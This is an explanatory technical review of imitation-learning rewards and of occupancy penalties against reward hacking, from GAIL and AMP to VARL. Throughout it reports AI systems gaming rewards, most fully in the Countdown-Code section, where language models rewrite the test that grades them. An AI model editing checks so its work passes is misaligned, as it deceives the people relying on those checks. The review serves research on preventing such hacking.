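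They also studied details that papers often leave out. How they scaled the inputs to the discriminator and policy often affected performance more than which reward or reinforcement learning algorithm they used. Starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning helped little on most tasks. The policy began well but deteriorated quickly because its first updates relied on randomly initialised networks, including the discriminator. Language models usually start from SFT, so they could lose some of their initial human likeness in the same way.

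### Searching for a better reward

Chirra and colleagues searched automatically for new reward formulas. They gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini pairs of existing formulas with their results and asked it to write a better one, repeating this over several generations until they had tested 200 candidates. To test each candidate, they used it to train a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. They selected formulas by how closely the policy's behaviour matched the demonstrations, not by game score. They measured the match with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one set of samples must move to coincide with the other.

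With $\ell=\ln(\rho/\pi)$, the winning formula is

$$r=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,[\tanh(\ell)+1]=D\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2+\pi^2},$$

where $\sigma(\ell)=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, which equals $D$. The second factor sharply reduces the reward for behaviour that is much more common in the policy than in the demonstrations. In the email example, "Hi" earns 0.83, "Hello" 0.68 and "Dear" only 0.002.

Chirra and colleagues found that nearly random play in Space Invaders had a log ratio of about −2. At that ratio, GAIL's reward is 0.127, or 18% of its reward for a perfect match. The new formula gives less than 1%. They argue that GAIL's rewards for poor behaviour add noise to training. Plain $D$, which lacks the second factor, did worse than the full formula in a separate test on the same game.

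On Space Invaders, the new formula reduced the distance to the demonstrations by 20% relative to GAIL and raised the score by 12.5%. It also beat the four older formulas on two other games. On five simulated robots it had the best average, although its median was slightly below that of AIRL. The advantage depended on how the researchers regularised the discriminator. Averaged over three games, with the expert's score as 1, the new formula scored higher than GAIL with weight decay (0.96 to 0.76) and with spectral normalisation (0.80 to 0.32). Without regularisation, GAIL was slightly ahead, at 0.85 to 0.80.

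By the argument about rates above, the researchers' formula corresponds to a valid divergence in the family that includes KL and Jensen–Shannon, because it always rises with $\rho/\pi$. The researchers say it doesn't, and caution that it therefore comes without guarantees. A bigger worry is that all the demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The results of Orsini and colleagues suggest that a ranking of reward formulas on such data may change with human data.

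### A task reward plus a style reward

Imitation alone gives a policy no reason to pursue a goal that the demonstrations don't contain. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, combined a discriminator with a separate task reward to train animated characters in a physics simulator. AMP stands for adversarial motion priors. The total reward at each step is

$$r=0.5\,r_{\text{task}}+0.5\,r_{\text{style}}.$$

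The task reward might measure progress towards a target, while the style reward comes from a discriminator trained on recordings of human movement. These recordings show how a body moved but not the forces that moved it, so the discriminator classifies pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the growth of learning from observations alone as one of the field's main recent trends.

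Peng and colleagues built the discriminator's feature map from the motion of the pelvis, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. They left out all information about the task, so the same unlabeled recordings can provide a style for many tasks.

They also replaced cross-entropy with a least-squares objective. The discriminator learns to output 1 for human movement and −1 for the policy's, and its output $d$ determines the style reward:

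$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\!\left[0,\;1-\tfrac14(d-1)^2\right].$$

The optimal discriminator output is $d=(\rho-\pi)/(\rho+\pi)$, which equals $2D^*-1$, so the reward becomes $1-(1-D^*)^2$. This reward is 0.75 when $\pi=\rho$ and stays between 0 and 1, so an extreme discriminator score can't outweigh the task reward. Because the style reward is never negative, it also favours longer episodes, which suits a character that has to stay upright.

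In one task the character had to move in a given direction at a speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. With about seven minutes of recorded walking, jogging and running, it reached 90% of the maximum task reward and changed gait as the required speed rose. With recordings of walking only, it reached 46%, because it kept walking even when the task required running. It reached 63% with recordings of running only and couldn't match the slower speeds. The style reward kept the character's movement human even when the task reward favoured other movement, but it also prevented the character from using a human gait that was missing from the data.

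The discriminator is given only about a thirtieth of a second of motion at a time, so it doesn't constrain the order of movements. A character trained on separate recordings of walking and punching learned to walk up to a target and punch it. Another learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forwards, though no recording showed this. This freedom is useful in animation, but it also means that such a discriminator could miss a sequence unlike human behavior if each movement in it is ordinary.

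Peng and colleagues also trained characters to imitate single recordings and compared AMP with motion tracking, which rewards a character for matching the recorded pose at each moment. Tracking matched the recording more closely for 18 of 20 movements, though often only slightly. For walking, the average error was 3.0 centimetres with AMP and 1.8 with tracking. AMP failed to reproduce a front flip, and the character shuffled forwards instead to avoid falling. When the researchers removed speeds from the discriminator's input, a character that should have rolled tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. With large datasets, policies tended to copy only a few of the recorded behaviours, so training a discriminator on varied data doesn't guarantee varied behaviour.

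Roboticists have since used AMP to train walking robots. Peng and colleagues note that natural movement tends to be safe and to save energy, which makes it useful for robots.

### Fixed features or learned ones

A discriminator learns for itself which features distinguish people from the policy. Designers can instead choose the features in advance and reward the policy for matching their human averages. This is equivalent to using a very simple discriminator. If $f$ is a vector of fixed features and the discriminator can only take a weighted sum of them, with weights $w$ of total length at most 1, the largest difference it can find is

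$$\max_{\|w\|\le1} w\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[f]\big)=\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[f]\big\|.$$

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* includes this method as a baseline. It matched the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations. On Humanoid, it scored about 5,100 with 80 demonstrations and about 5,200 with 240, roughly half of GAIL's score. The small gain from more data suggests that the features limited its performance. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it did worse than random actions.

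Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, revived the idea for language models with much richer features. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, takes features from a frozen copy of the model itself, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its depth. For each context $c$, the policy writes several continuations $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$, and the frozen copy turns each of them, and the real continuation $y$, into a vector $\phi$. The reward for continuation $j$ is

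$$r_j=2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k).$$

The first term rewards similarity to the real text, and the second penalises similarity to the policy's other attempts. If each greeting in the email example had its own feature, the average reward would be $2(\rho-\pi)$, or 1.0 for "Hi", 0.4 for "Hello" and −1.4 for "Dear". Without the second term, the rewards would be 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the best policy would always write "Hi". The second term therefore serves the same purpose as continuing to train the discriminator in GAIL.

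The feature-matching reward depends on the difference between human and policy frequencies, whereas a discriminator estimates their ratio. If people produce an output once in a million times and the policy produces it 1% of the time, the output would get a reward of −0.02 from feature matching, assuming it has its own feature, and −9.2 from the AIRL formula. A learned discriminator can therefore penalise rare but very unhuman outputs much more heavily, provided its training data includes enough of them to learn the ratio.

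Matching averages can also miss differences in spread. If half of human answers have 10 words and half have 30, a policy that always writes 20 words matches the average length exactly. A discriminator given the length would soon recognise the 20-word answers. A rich enough set of fixed features, such as one that includes the square of the length, would also reveal the difference. Jelassi and colleagues do not prove that their own features are rich enough, but they conjecture that features from a large network come close.

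They compared feature matching with SFT and RLVR on coding and translation. For coding, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a set of programming questions and tested it on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programs. RLVR raised accuracy, but it made the model worse at predicting the dataset's solutions than it was before training, and moved its average features further from those of the solutions. Feature matching gave the best results on all three measures. It used continuations of only 8 tokens in training, but its advantage in matching features grew on longer continuations.

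The result for features is partly expected, because the method trains on that measure. The improvement in prediction is more surprising because SFT optimises prediction directly, although the new method's general form can also include the SFT objective. Feature matching also did substantially better than SFT on raw GitHub code, where RLVR had no automatic check to use.

Fixed features avoid the instability of training two networks against each other, and the policy can't change what they measure. A learned discriminator can detect a difference that nobody anticipated, though it may also learn an irrelevant cue. The comparisons with SFT and RLVR don't show which approach would keep a language model closer to human data, because neither SFT nor RLVR uses a learned discriminator.

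## Multi-step tasks: matching actions or matching the situations reached

A policy can stay close to a reference policy in every decision and still reach situations that the reference policy almost never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a policy that sets insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, but the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy has almost the same distribution of doses, but the patient's glucose level is typically far outside the healthy range.

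### How small changes add up

Suppose the reference policy's doses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a new policy lowers the average by $0.1\sigma$ without changing the spread. The KL divergence is then $0.1^2/2$, or 0.005 nats per dose. If nothing corrects the shortfall, it grows to $0.1n\sigma$ after $n$ doses, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to $\sqrt n\,\sigma$. After 900 doses, the new policy's average total is three standard deviations below the reference policy's. The reference policy would reach a total that low about once in 740 runs.

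The penalty on the 900th dose is still only 0.005 nats. Another policy that alternated between $0.1\sigma$ too little and $0.1\sigma$ too much would receive the same per-action penalty on every dose, even though its errors cancel and the total stays normal.

The divergence adds up to 4.5 nats over the run, which in this example is also the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of total insulin. In general, the sum over a run is an upper limit on the divergence between the situations reached. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on updating teams of language models, proves a related limit on the shift in visited states. That limit grows with the square root of the average per-token divergence. A strong enough per-action penalty therefore keeps a policy in familiar situations, but it also restricts harmless changes such as the alternating doses.

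Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of per-action penalties, including KL, can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their example, the reference policy has a small probability at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, and the new policy doubles that probability. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the probability rises from 1% to 2%, which gives a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats in the good state but reduces the time spent there by a third. The proxy reward is higher in the bad state, so the penalised proxy rises while the true reward falls. They fix the penalty before choosing a long enough task, so the proof doesn't rule out a penalty adjusted to a task of known length.

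### A lower bound on the true reward

The alternative is to penalise the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this by defining what makes a proxy reward reasonable. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys.

Let $\mu_\pi$ be the policy's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference policy. For both the proxy and the true reward, subtract the average under the reference policy and divide by the standard deviation there. Call the results $\tilde Z$ and $Z$. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

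$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde Z Z]=r>0.$$

This puts no condition on states the reference policy never visits. A learned reward also qualifies if it is accurate enough on the reference policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error there is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance, $r$ is at least 0.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues say a policy trained on such a proxy is reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's. In their traffic simulation, the trained car stops permanently on a motorway slip road. The cars behind it can't join the motorway, so traffic already there moves faster and the average speed rises, but the blocked drivers never finish their journeys.

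Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

where the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum\frac{(P-Q)^2}{Q}=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac PQ\right]-1.$$

The proof isolates the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, $\tilde Z-rZ$, which has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So the unexplained part can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the gain in proxy reward, and the rest must come from the true reward.

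For example, with $r=0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, the unexplained part can add at most $0.6\times0.5=0.3$ standard deviations to the proxy. If the proxy has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, at least $0.4-0.3=0.1$ of that comes from the true reward, which has therefore risen by at least $0.1/0.8=0.125$ standard deviations.

The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. If the bound is above zero, the policy has improved on the reference. But Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where some policy improves both rewards and the bound can't rise above zero. The theorem therefore gives a way to avoid reward hacking but doesn't guarantee improvement. It also requires the rewards to have finite variance and the policy to visit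 only what the reference policy also visits.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation $r$. With $g$ for the gain in the standardised proxy, it is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2-g^2)}.$$

Any gain of $g$ requires a chi-squared divergence of at least $g^2$, and this formula penalises only the divergence above $g^2$. In the example above, it raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.125 to 0.14.

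### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

Chi-squared is much more sensitive than KL to rare states. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million output rises to 1% of the total, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. Applying KL to occupancy measures instead of actions doesn't by itself remove the weakness that Kwa and colleagues proved for heavy-tailed rewards.

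Software can calculate action probabilities exactly, but it can't do the same for the frequency of every state in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator, with the same loss as GAIL, to tell the policy's runs from the reference policy's. Its output $d$ estimates $\ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}})$ for each state and action, and training then uses one of two adjusted rewards:

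$$\tilde R-\lambda d\quad\text{(KL)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde R-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d}\quad\text{(chi-squared)}.$$

If the policy visits a state ten times as often as the reference policy does, $d$ is 2.3 and $e^d$ is 10. If it visits the state a thousand times as often, $d$ rises only to 6.9, while $e^d$ rises to 1,000. The KL version amounts to adding the AIRL reward to the proxy, with the reference policy's runs in place of demonstrations.

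The method is called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Each round collects runs from both policies, updates the discriminator, adjusts the rewards and then updates the policy with PPO. Because the exponential magnifies errors in $d$, ORPO clips the discriminator's term and drops the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating $\chi^2$. Training without clipping failed with numerical errors, but making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller made little difference.

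Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained its discriminator too little. With only a few updates per round, the discriminator underestimated how unusual some states were, and policies still visited states that the reference policy rarely or never reached. More training of the discriminator greatly reduced these visits. The researchers detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they caution that the discriminator might have failed to recognise rare states.

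### What the experiments separate

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in four control tasks and in RLHF. Two of the control tasks were the insulin and traffic tasks. In the third, a policy chose lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy left out political downsides. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes in a small gridworld, and the proxy gave extra reward for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato appear watered. The table gives each method's median true reward over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for that method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better everywhere.

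| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Per-action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
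| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The discriminator here compares the policy with the reference policy's runs, not with human recordings. The glucose reference, for instance, imitates an automatic controller, and the traffic reference imitates a standard mathematical model of human driving. Because every method uses the reference policy as its target, the study isolates the effects of level and divergence, but it does not test whether human recordings would make a better target.

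On the glucose task, most of the gain came from replacing per-action KL with KL on state-action occupancy, which raised the score from −73.4 to −48.9. Switching from KL to chi-squared then added only 1.3. Per-action KL did not improve on the reference policy at any of the 14 coefficients tried. In the gridworld, making both changes raised the score from 6.33 to 9.17. Occupancy KL alone gained only a little, and per-action chi-squared did no better than per-action KL.

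A per-action penalty can also work well over many steps. In the traffic task, it achieved about 70% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, compared with 84% for the best occupancy penalty. In the pandemic task, the best method achieved only about a fifth of the available improvement. That method used a KL penalty on states alone, so chi-squared was not the best choice in every task.

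These results depend on choosing the coefficient by true reward, which Liu and colleagues note a designer can't measure during training. On glucose, five times the best coefficient for the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy gave −113.3, far below the reference policy. On traffic, some seeds hacked the reward at half the best coefficient. But in all four control tasks, the best chi-squared result came at a coefficient of $0.2\tilde\sigma$, which the theory would prescribe for a correlation of about 0.98. A designer could at least start from this value without knowing the true reward.

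### Single responses

In ordinary RLHF, matching actions is equivalent to matching the situations reached. The prompts come from a dataset and the policy can't influence them, so the ratio of occupancy measures equals the ratio of response probabilities. For KL, the two are also equivalent when each token is treated as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text.

For the RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the scores of a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. The true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the SFT model and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs across seeds (0.27).

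The difference in reliability was clearer. GPT-4o-mini preferred the chi-squared policies to the SFT model between 52% and 54% of the time across seeds, and the KL policies between 12% and 54% of the time because of reward hacking in one run. Chi-squared also improved on the SFT model over a hundredfold range of coefficients, while KL did so only over about a threefold range.

For the KL penalty in this comparison, however, Laidlaw and colleagues put the $K_3$ estimator in the loss, which, as shown earlier, gives the gradient of forward KL rather than the usual reverse KL. By the same calculation, their chi-squared term gives that gradient plus half the gradient of chi-squared. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding chi-squared to forward KL, and a correctly estimated reverse KL penalty might have done better or worse.

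Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) give a different theoretical argument for chi-squared in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, for training on a fixed set of preferences. They replace the logarithm of $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which DPO uses to compare answers, with $z+\ln z$. This corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL together.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy under KL can multiply an answer's reference probability by up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is roughly $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. Suppose a faulty reward model assigns 1 to a nonsense answer with a reference probability of one in a million, and 0 to everything else. At $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under KL gives the nonsense answer 99.8% of the time, while under the mixed penalty its probability rises only to about 18 in a million. The mixed penalty also slows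 the discovery of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, because the same limit applies to them.

To perform nearly as well as a given policy, Huang and colleagues' method needs a number of comparisons that grows with that policy's average density ratio, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$. For DPO, the number needed can depend on the policy that the data covers worst, even if a well-covered policy would be good enough. Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes, among other things, that the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty.

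Huang and colleagues tested their chi-squared method and DPO on the Reddit summarisation task. At $\beta=0.05$, after one pass through the data, their method had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. At $\beta=0.005$, after four passes, their method had a win rate of 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. As in the RLHF experiment, the chi-squared penalty mainly protected against a coefficient that was too small. Their theory covers single responses, and they leave multi-step tasks to future work.

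### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty can fail if good behaviour lies far from the reference policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four gridworlds, with three policies in each. The "frozen" policy learned in a safe version of the task where hacking was impossible, the hacking policy learned from the proxy reward, and the intended policy learned from the true reward. They asked whether any positive weight $\lambda$ on the distance from the frozen policy would rank the intended policy above the other two.

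Suppose the frozen policy scores 10 points on the proxy, the intended policy 12 and the hacking policy 30. The intended policy is at distance 2 from the frozen one, and the hacking policy is at distance 3. The intended policy beats the frozen one only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below $(12-10)/2=1$, and it beats the hacking policy only if $\lambda$ is above $(30-12)/(3-2)=18$. No $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so any weight large enough to prevent the hack also prevents the intended improvement.

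The table gives the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable weight existed. The "soft" policies are more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values, while the "greedy" ones take the action with the highest estimated value 95% of the time and a random action the other 5%.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
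| Soft, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the intended policy collects diamonds worth 1 point per step. A switch changes the recorded reward for rocks from −1 to 10, but their true value stays the same. No weight worked for any seed. In Absent Supervisor, where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching, some weight always worked for the soft policies.

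Different reference policies may explain why the tomato results differ from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose occupancy penalty succeeded in a similar task. Their reference policy was much closer to the goal. They trained it on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so a policy could improve on it mostly by removing mistakes. Opryshko and colleagues took their frozen policy from a different version of the task.

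In their feasibility test, Opryshko and colleagues ranked ready-made policies and trained none with the penalty. Training might find a fourth policy that avoids the hack and still improves on the frozen one. The results don't contradict the lower bound, since a large enough penalty weight can still prevent hacking, though it would also prevent any improvement.

The paper's own method doesn't use a distance penalty. Before learning from a new experience whose reward differs from its prediction, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if including it would lower the expected return, according to the agent's current estimates. In all four gridworlds, this method did about as well as training on the true reward. The agent needs initial data free of hacking, and it can't recognise a hack to which it already assigns a high value.

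### Agents that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to diverge for language models once training involves long conversations or tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, the state is the instruction plus every earlier action and every response from the environment. With such a complete history, the environment's own probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel in the density ratio:

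$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

The KL divergence between occupancy measures is then the discounted sum of the per-action divergences, even if the environment responds randomly. Software can already calculate this divergence from token probabilities, so estimating it with a discriminator that receives the full transcript would only add error.

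The two penalties differ only if the discriminator receives a summary that many histories share, such as the contents of a folder. An agent might delete a project's tests through many different command sequences, each unremarkable. They all leave a folder without tests, which a discriminator could learn to recognise as rare. The choice of feature map, which produces the summary, therefore matters as much as the choice between matching actions and matching occupancy.

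*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) makes this choice explicit. It describes two versions of imitation, one that rewards each token given the text before it and one that treats the whole response as a single action. Its own method, PARED, compares selected features of the response instead of the raw text.

Some failures in multi-turn tasks can be caught without an occupancy penalty. The agents in *VAGEN* (2025), which act on images over several turns, came to repeat sentences that had earned high rewards, even in states where those sentences were wrong. A discriminator given only the sentences could miss this, because each one is normal in some states. A per-action KL penalty could catch it, since a reasonable reference model would rarely produce those sentences in the states where they are wrong. *VAGEN* instead subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever a response was both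 repetitive and inaccurate, which works only for a fault that someone has already noticed.

For tool-using agents, the data needed to compare the situations reached as well as the actions is often already available. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, for example, tests only the state of the environment at the end of each run. A discriminator could compare these final states with those from human runs, but it would miss harmful steps that leave no trace at the end, such as copying a password, unless it also received the commands or intermediate states.

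## A direct comparison in language models: bug fixes, stories and a hackable test

Damani and colleagues used a discriminator to compare a policy with demonstrations, rather than with a reference policy as Laidlaw and colleagues did. Damani's team also trained the same models with KL penalties towards a model fine-tuned on those demonstrations, so both methods drew on the same data. The tasks were repairing programs, writing stories, and solving arithmetic puzzles checked by a test that the model could edit.

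### Multiplying the check by the discriminator's score

Damani and colleagues call their method verifier-gated adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL). The reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

The first factor is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. The second is the discriminator's score for the features that the feature map $\phi$ extracts from the output. Most earlier work of this kind with language models used a discriminator for tasks that had no automatic check. VARL is meant for tasks whose check is incomplete.

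The discriminator is a language model with a classification layer on top. For each prompt, it trains on the demonstration and one of the policy's eight outputs, using only policy outputs that passed. If failures were included, it could learn mostly to recognise wrong answers, which get no reward anyway.

With an optimal discriminator, the average reward is

$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac14V\right),$$

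where $\alpha$ is the share of outputs that pass and $V$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence between the features of passing outputs and those of demonstrations. Damani and colleagues say the product makes correctness the primary objective. That is true of any single output, since passing always earns more than failing. Over many outputs, though, the policy can trade one factor against the other. A policy that passes 60% of the time and looks exactly like the demonstrations earns 0.30. One that passes 90% of the time with an average discriminator score of 0.3 earns 0.27.

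The product also makes some reward formulas unsuitable. The AIRL reward is negative on average whenever the policy differs from the demonstrations, but a failed answer earns zero, so a policy could increase its reward by failing more often. Plain $D$ avoids this because it is never negative. It also can't exceed 1, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

VARL does not replace the KL penalty on every task. The main reinforcement learning runs on stories used a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$ because Llama models trained unstably without it. The main runs on the other two tasks used no KL penalty.

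### Program repair

The repair task uses submissions to programming competitions. Each example has a problem description, a faulty program, unit tests and a person's fix. Damani and colleagues trained on 22,000 examples and tested on 500, with no problem appearing in both sets. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR, but kept its edits small. SFT also produced small edits but repaired fewer programs.

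One program contained two errors. It stored the result of Python's `.sort()` method, which returns nothing, and it used `^` for powers, which Python writes as `**`. The SFT model corrected only the second error. The RLVR model discarded the program and wrote a new one that took a different approach and was also wrong. The VARL model corrected both errors and changed nothing else.

Designers who already know they want small edits could penalize each changed token. The discriminator learned this preference from the human fixes, and that ability matters more in tasks where nobody can list the desired properties in advance.

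### Stories

For stories, Damani and colleagues used Reddit writing prompts that had highly rated human responses, 25,000 for training and 200 for testing. They first fine-tuned the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the human stories. No program can check whether a story is good, so the "verifiable" reward came from a Gemini model that picked the better of two stories. GPT-5.5 judged the final results, with instructions not to favour length, ornate vocabulary or dramatic subjects for their own sake.

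The discriminator compared descriptions of the stories rather than the stories themselves. Another Gemini model wrote each description, using at most three sentences under each of five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality.

VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. RLVR did slightly better, but with 200 test prompts the margin of error is about 6 points, so this lead could be chance. The difference in style was much clearer. More than half of the RLVR stories had an ominous tone, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. RLVR's stories also had the least variety and were the furthest from the human feature distribution. Training on the discriminator alone kept stories close to human ones but barely improved the win rate.

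The feature comparison may make VARL look slightly better than it is, because its discriminator used descriptions of tone, coherence and originality, and the evaluation counted labels for the same qualities. The two used different prompts and formats, so VARL was not trained on the evaluation, but a feature that neither prompt mentions could still have drifted.

The sample stories illustrate the differences. The prompt says that elves and dwarves were granted a portal to this realm, while humans made their own. In the SFT model's story, a man called Eric walks through a village and his heart "swelled with joy" three times. The RLVR story has a portal that "vomited forth a vast, sprawling river of humanity" and ends with one-line paragraphs about darkness and fire. VARL's story follows a farmer who rebuilds a missing brother's equipment to find him. It is the most ordinary of the three, though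 its plot is inconsistent, because the brother's belongings seem to be missing in one paragraph and the farmer is repairing them soon afterwards.

RLVR lost variety even though it had a KL penalty. In theory, the best policy under the penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded stories. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why training may never reach that policy. A network can easily learn to write one successful output, but it may be unable to reproduce the reference model's full distribution over successful outputs without also producing failures. If so, when $\beta$ is small, a policy that almost always succeeds with a few outputs scores better than a more varied one that fails more often.

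### A test the model can edit

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues designed the third task in *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and it returns both a solution file and the test that grades the solution. They trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, and only two learned to hack the test. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model that Damani and colleagues later used.

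Demonstrations made hacking more common. Khalifa and colleagues collected demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution. Such hacks appeared in 1.2% of the demonstrations. After SFT on this data, two more models went on to hack in more than 96% of final tests. Another experiment kept the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and varied the share that contained hacks. Qwen2.5-3B reached a hacking rate of about 19% when that share was 5%, and roughly half when it was 10% or 20%.

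Damani and colleagues used 15,000 training puzzles, 800 test puzzles and demonstrations from o4-mini, 10% of which were hacks. Their discriminator received the two returned files but not the reasoning that preceded them. The model trained with RLVR soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. The model trained with VARL came close to the accuracy of a model trained directly on the original test, with very little hacking. On one puzzle, where the goal was to make 56 from 2, 29 and 54, it tried eleven wrong expressions before finding $(54/2)+29$. SFT and discriminator-only training also led to little hacking, but neither improved accuracy much.

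Hacking appeared briefly during VARL training, around step 30, then fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as model-written and gave them low scores.

Damani and colleagues describe the task as returning the test unchanged, but the prompt they print doesn't forbid editing it. The place for the answer is marked in the solution file, yet the model is told to return edited versions of both files and to make the tests pass. A model that edits the test is exploiting an ambiguous instruction, which is less serious than breaking an explicit rule.

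The measure of hacking may also miss some hacks, because it counts only answers that pass the returned test but fail the original one. When Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without demonstrations, it hacked by changing the target in the solution file to a number it could reach, and never touched the test. If the original test reads the target from that file, such an answer passes both tests and counts as honest. This is less likely with demonstrations, since a larger Qwen model trained on o4-mini's examples almost always rewrote the test instead.

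### Three strengths of KL penalty

One alternative to VARL is to run SFT first and then RLVR with a KL penalty to the SFT model. Damani and colleagues tested this on stories and Countdown-Code with $\beta$ at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and compared it with VARL at $\beta=0.001$. On Countdown-Code, SFT followed by RLVR had a hacking rate above 96% at all three values, while VARL's rate was 1%.

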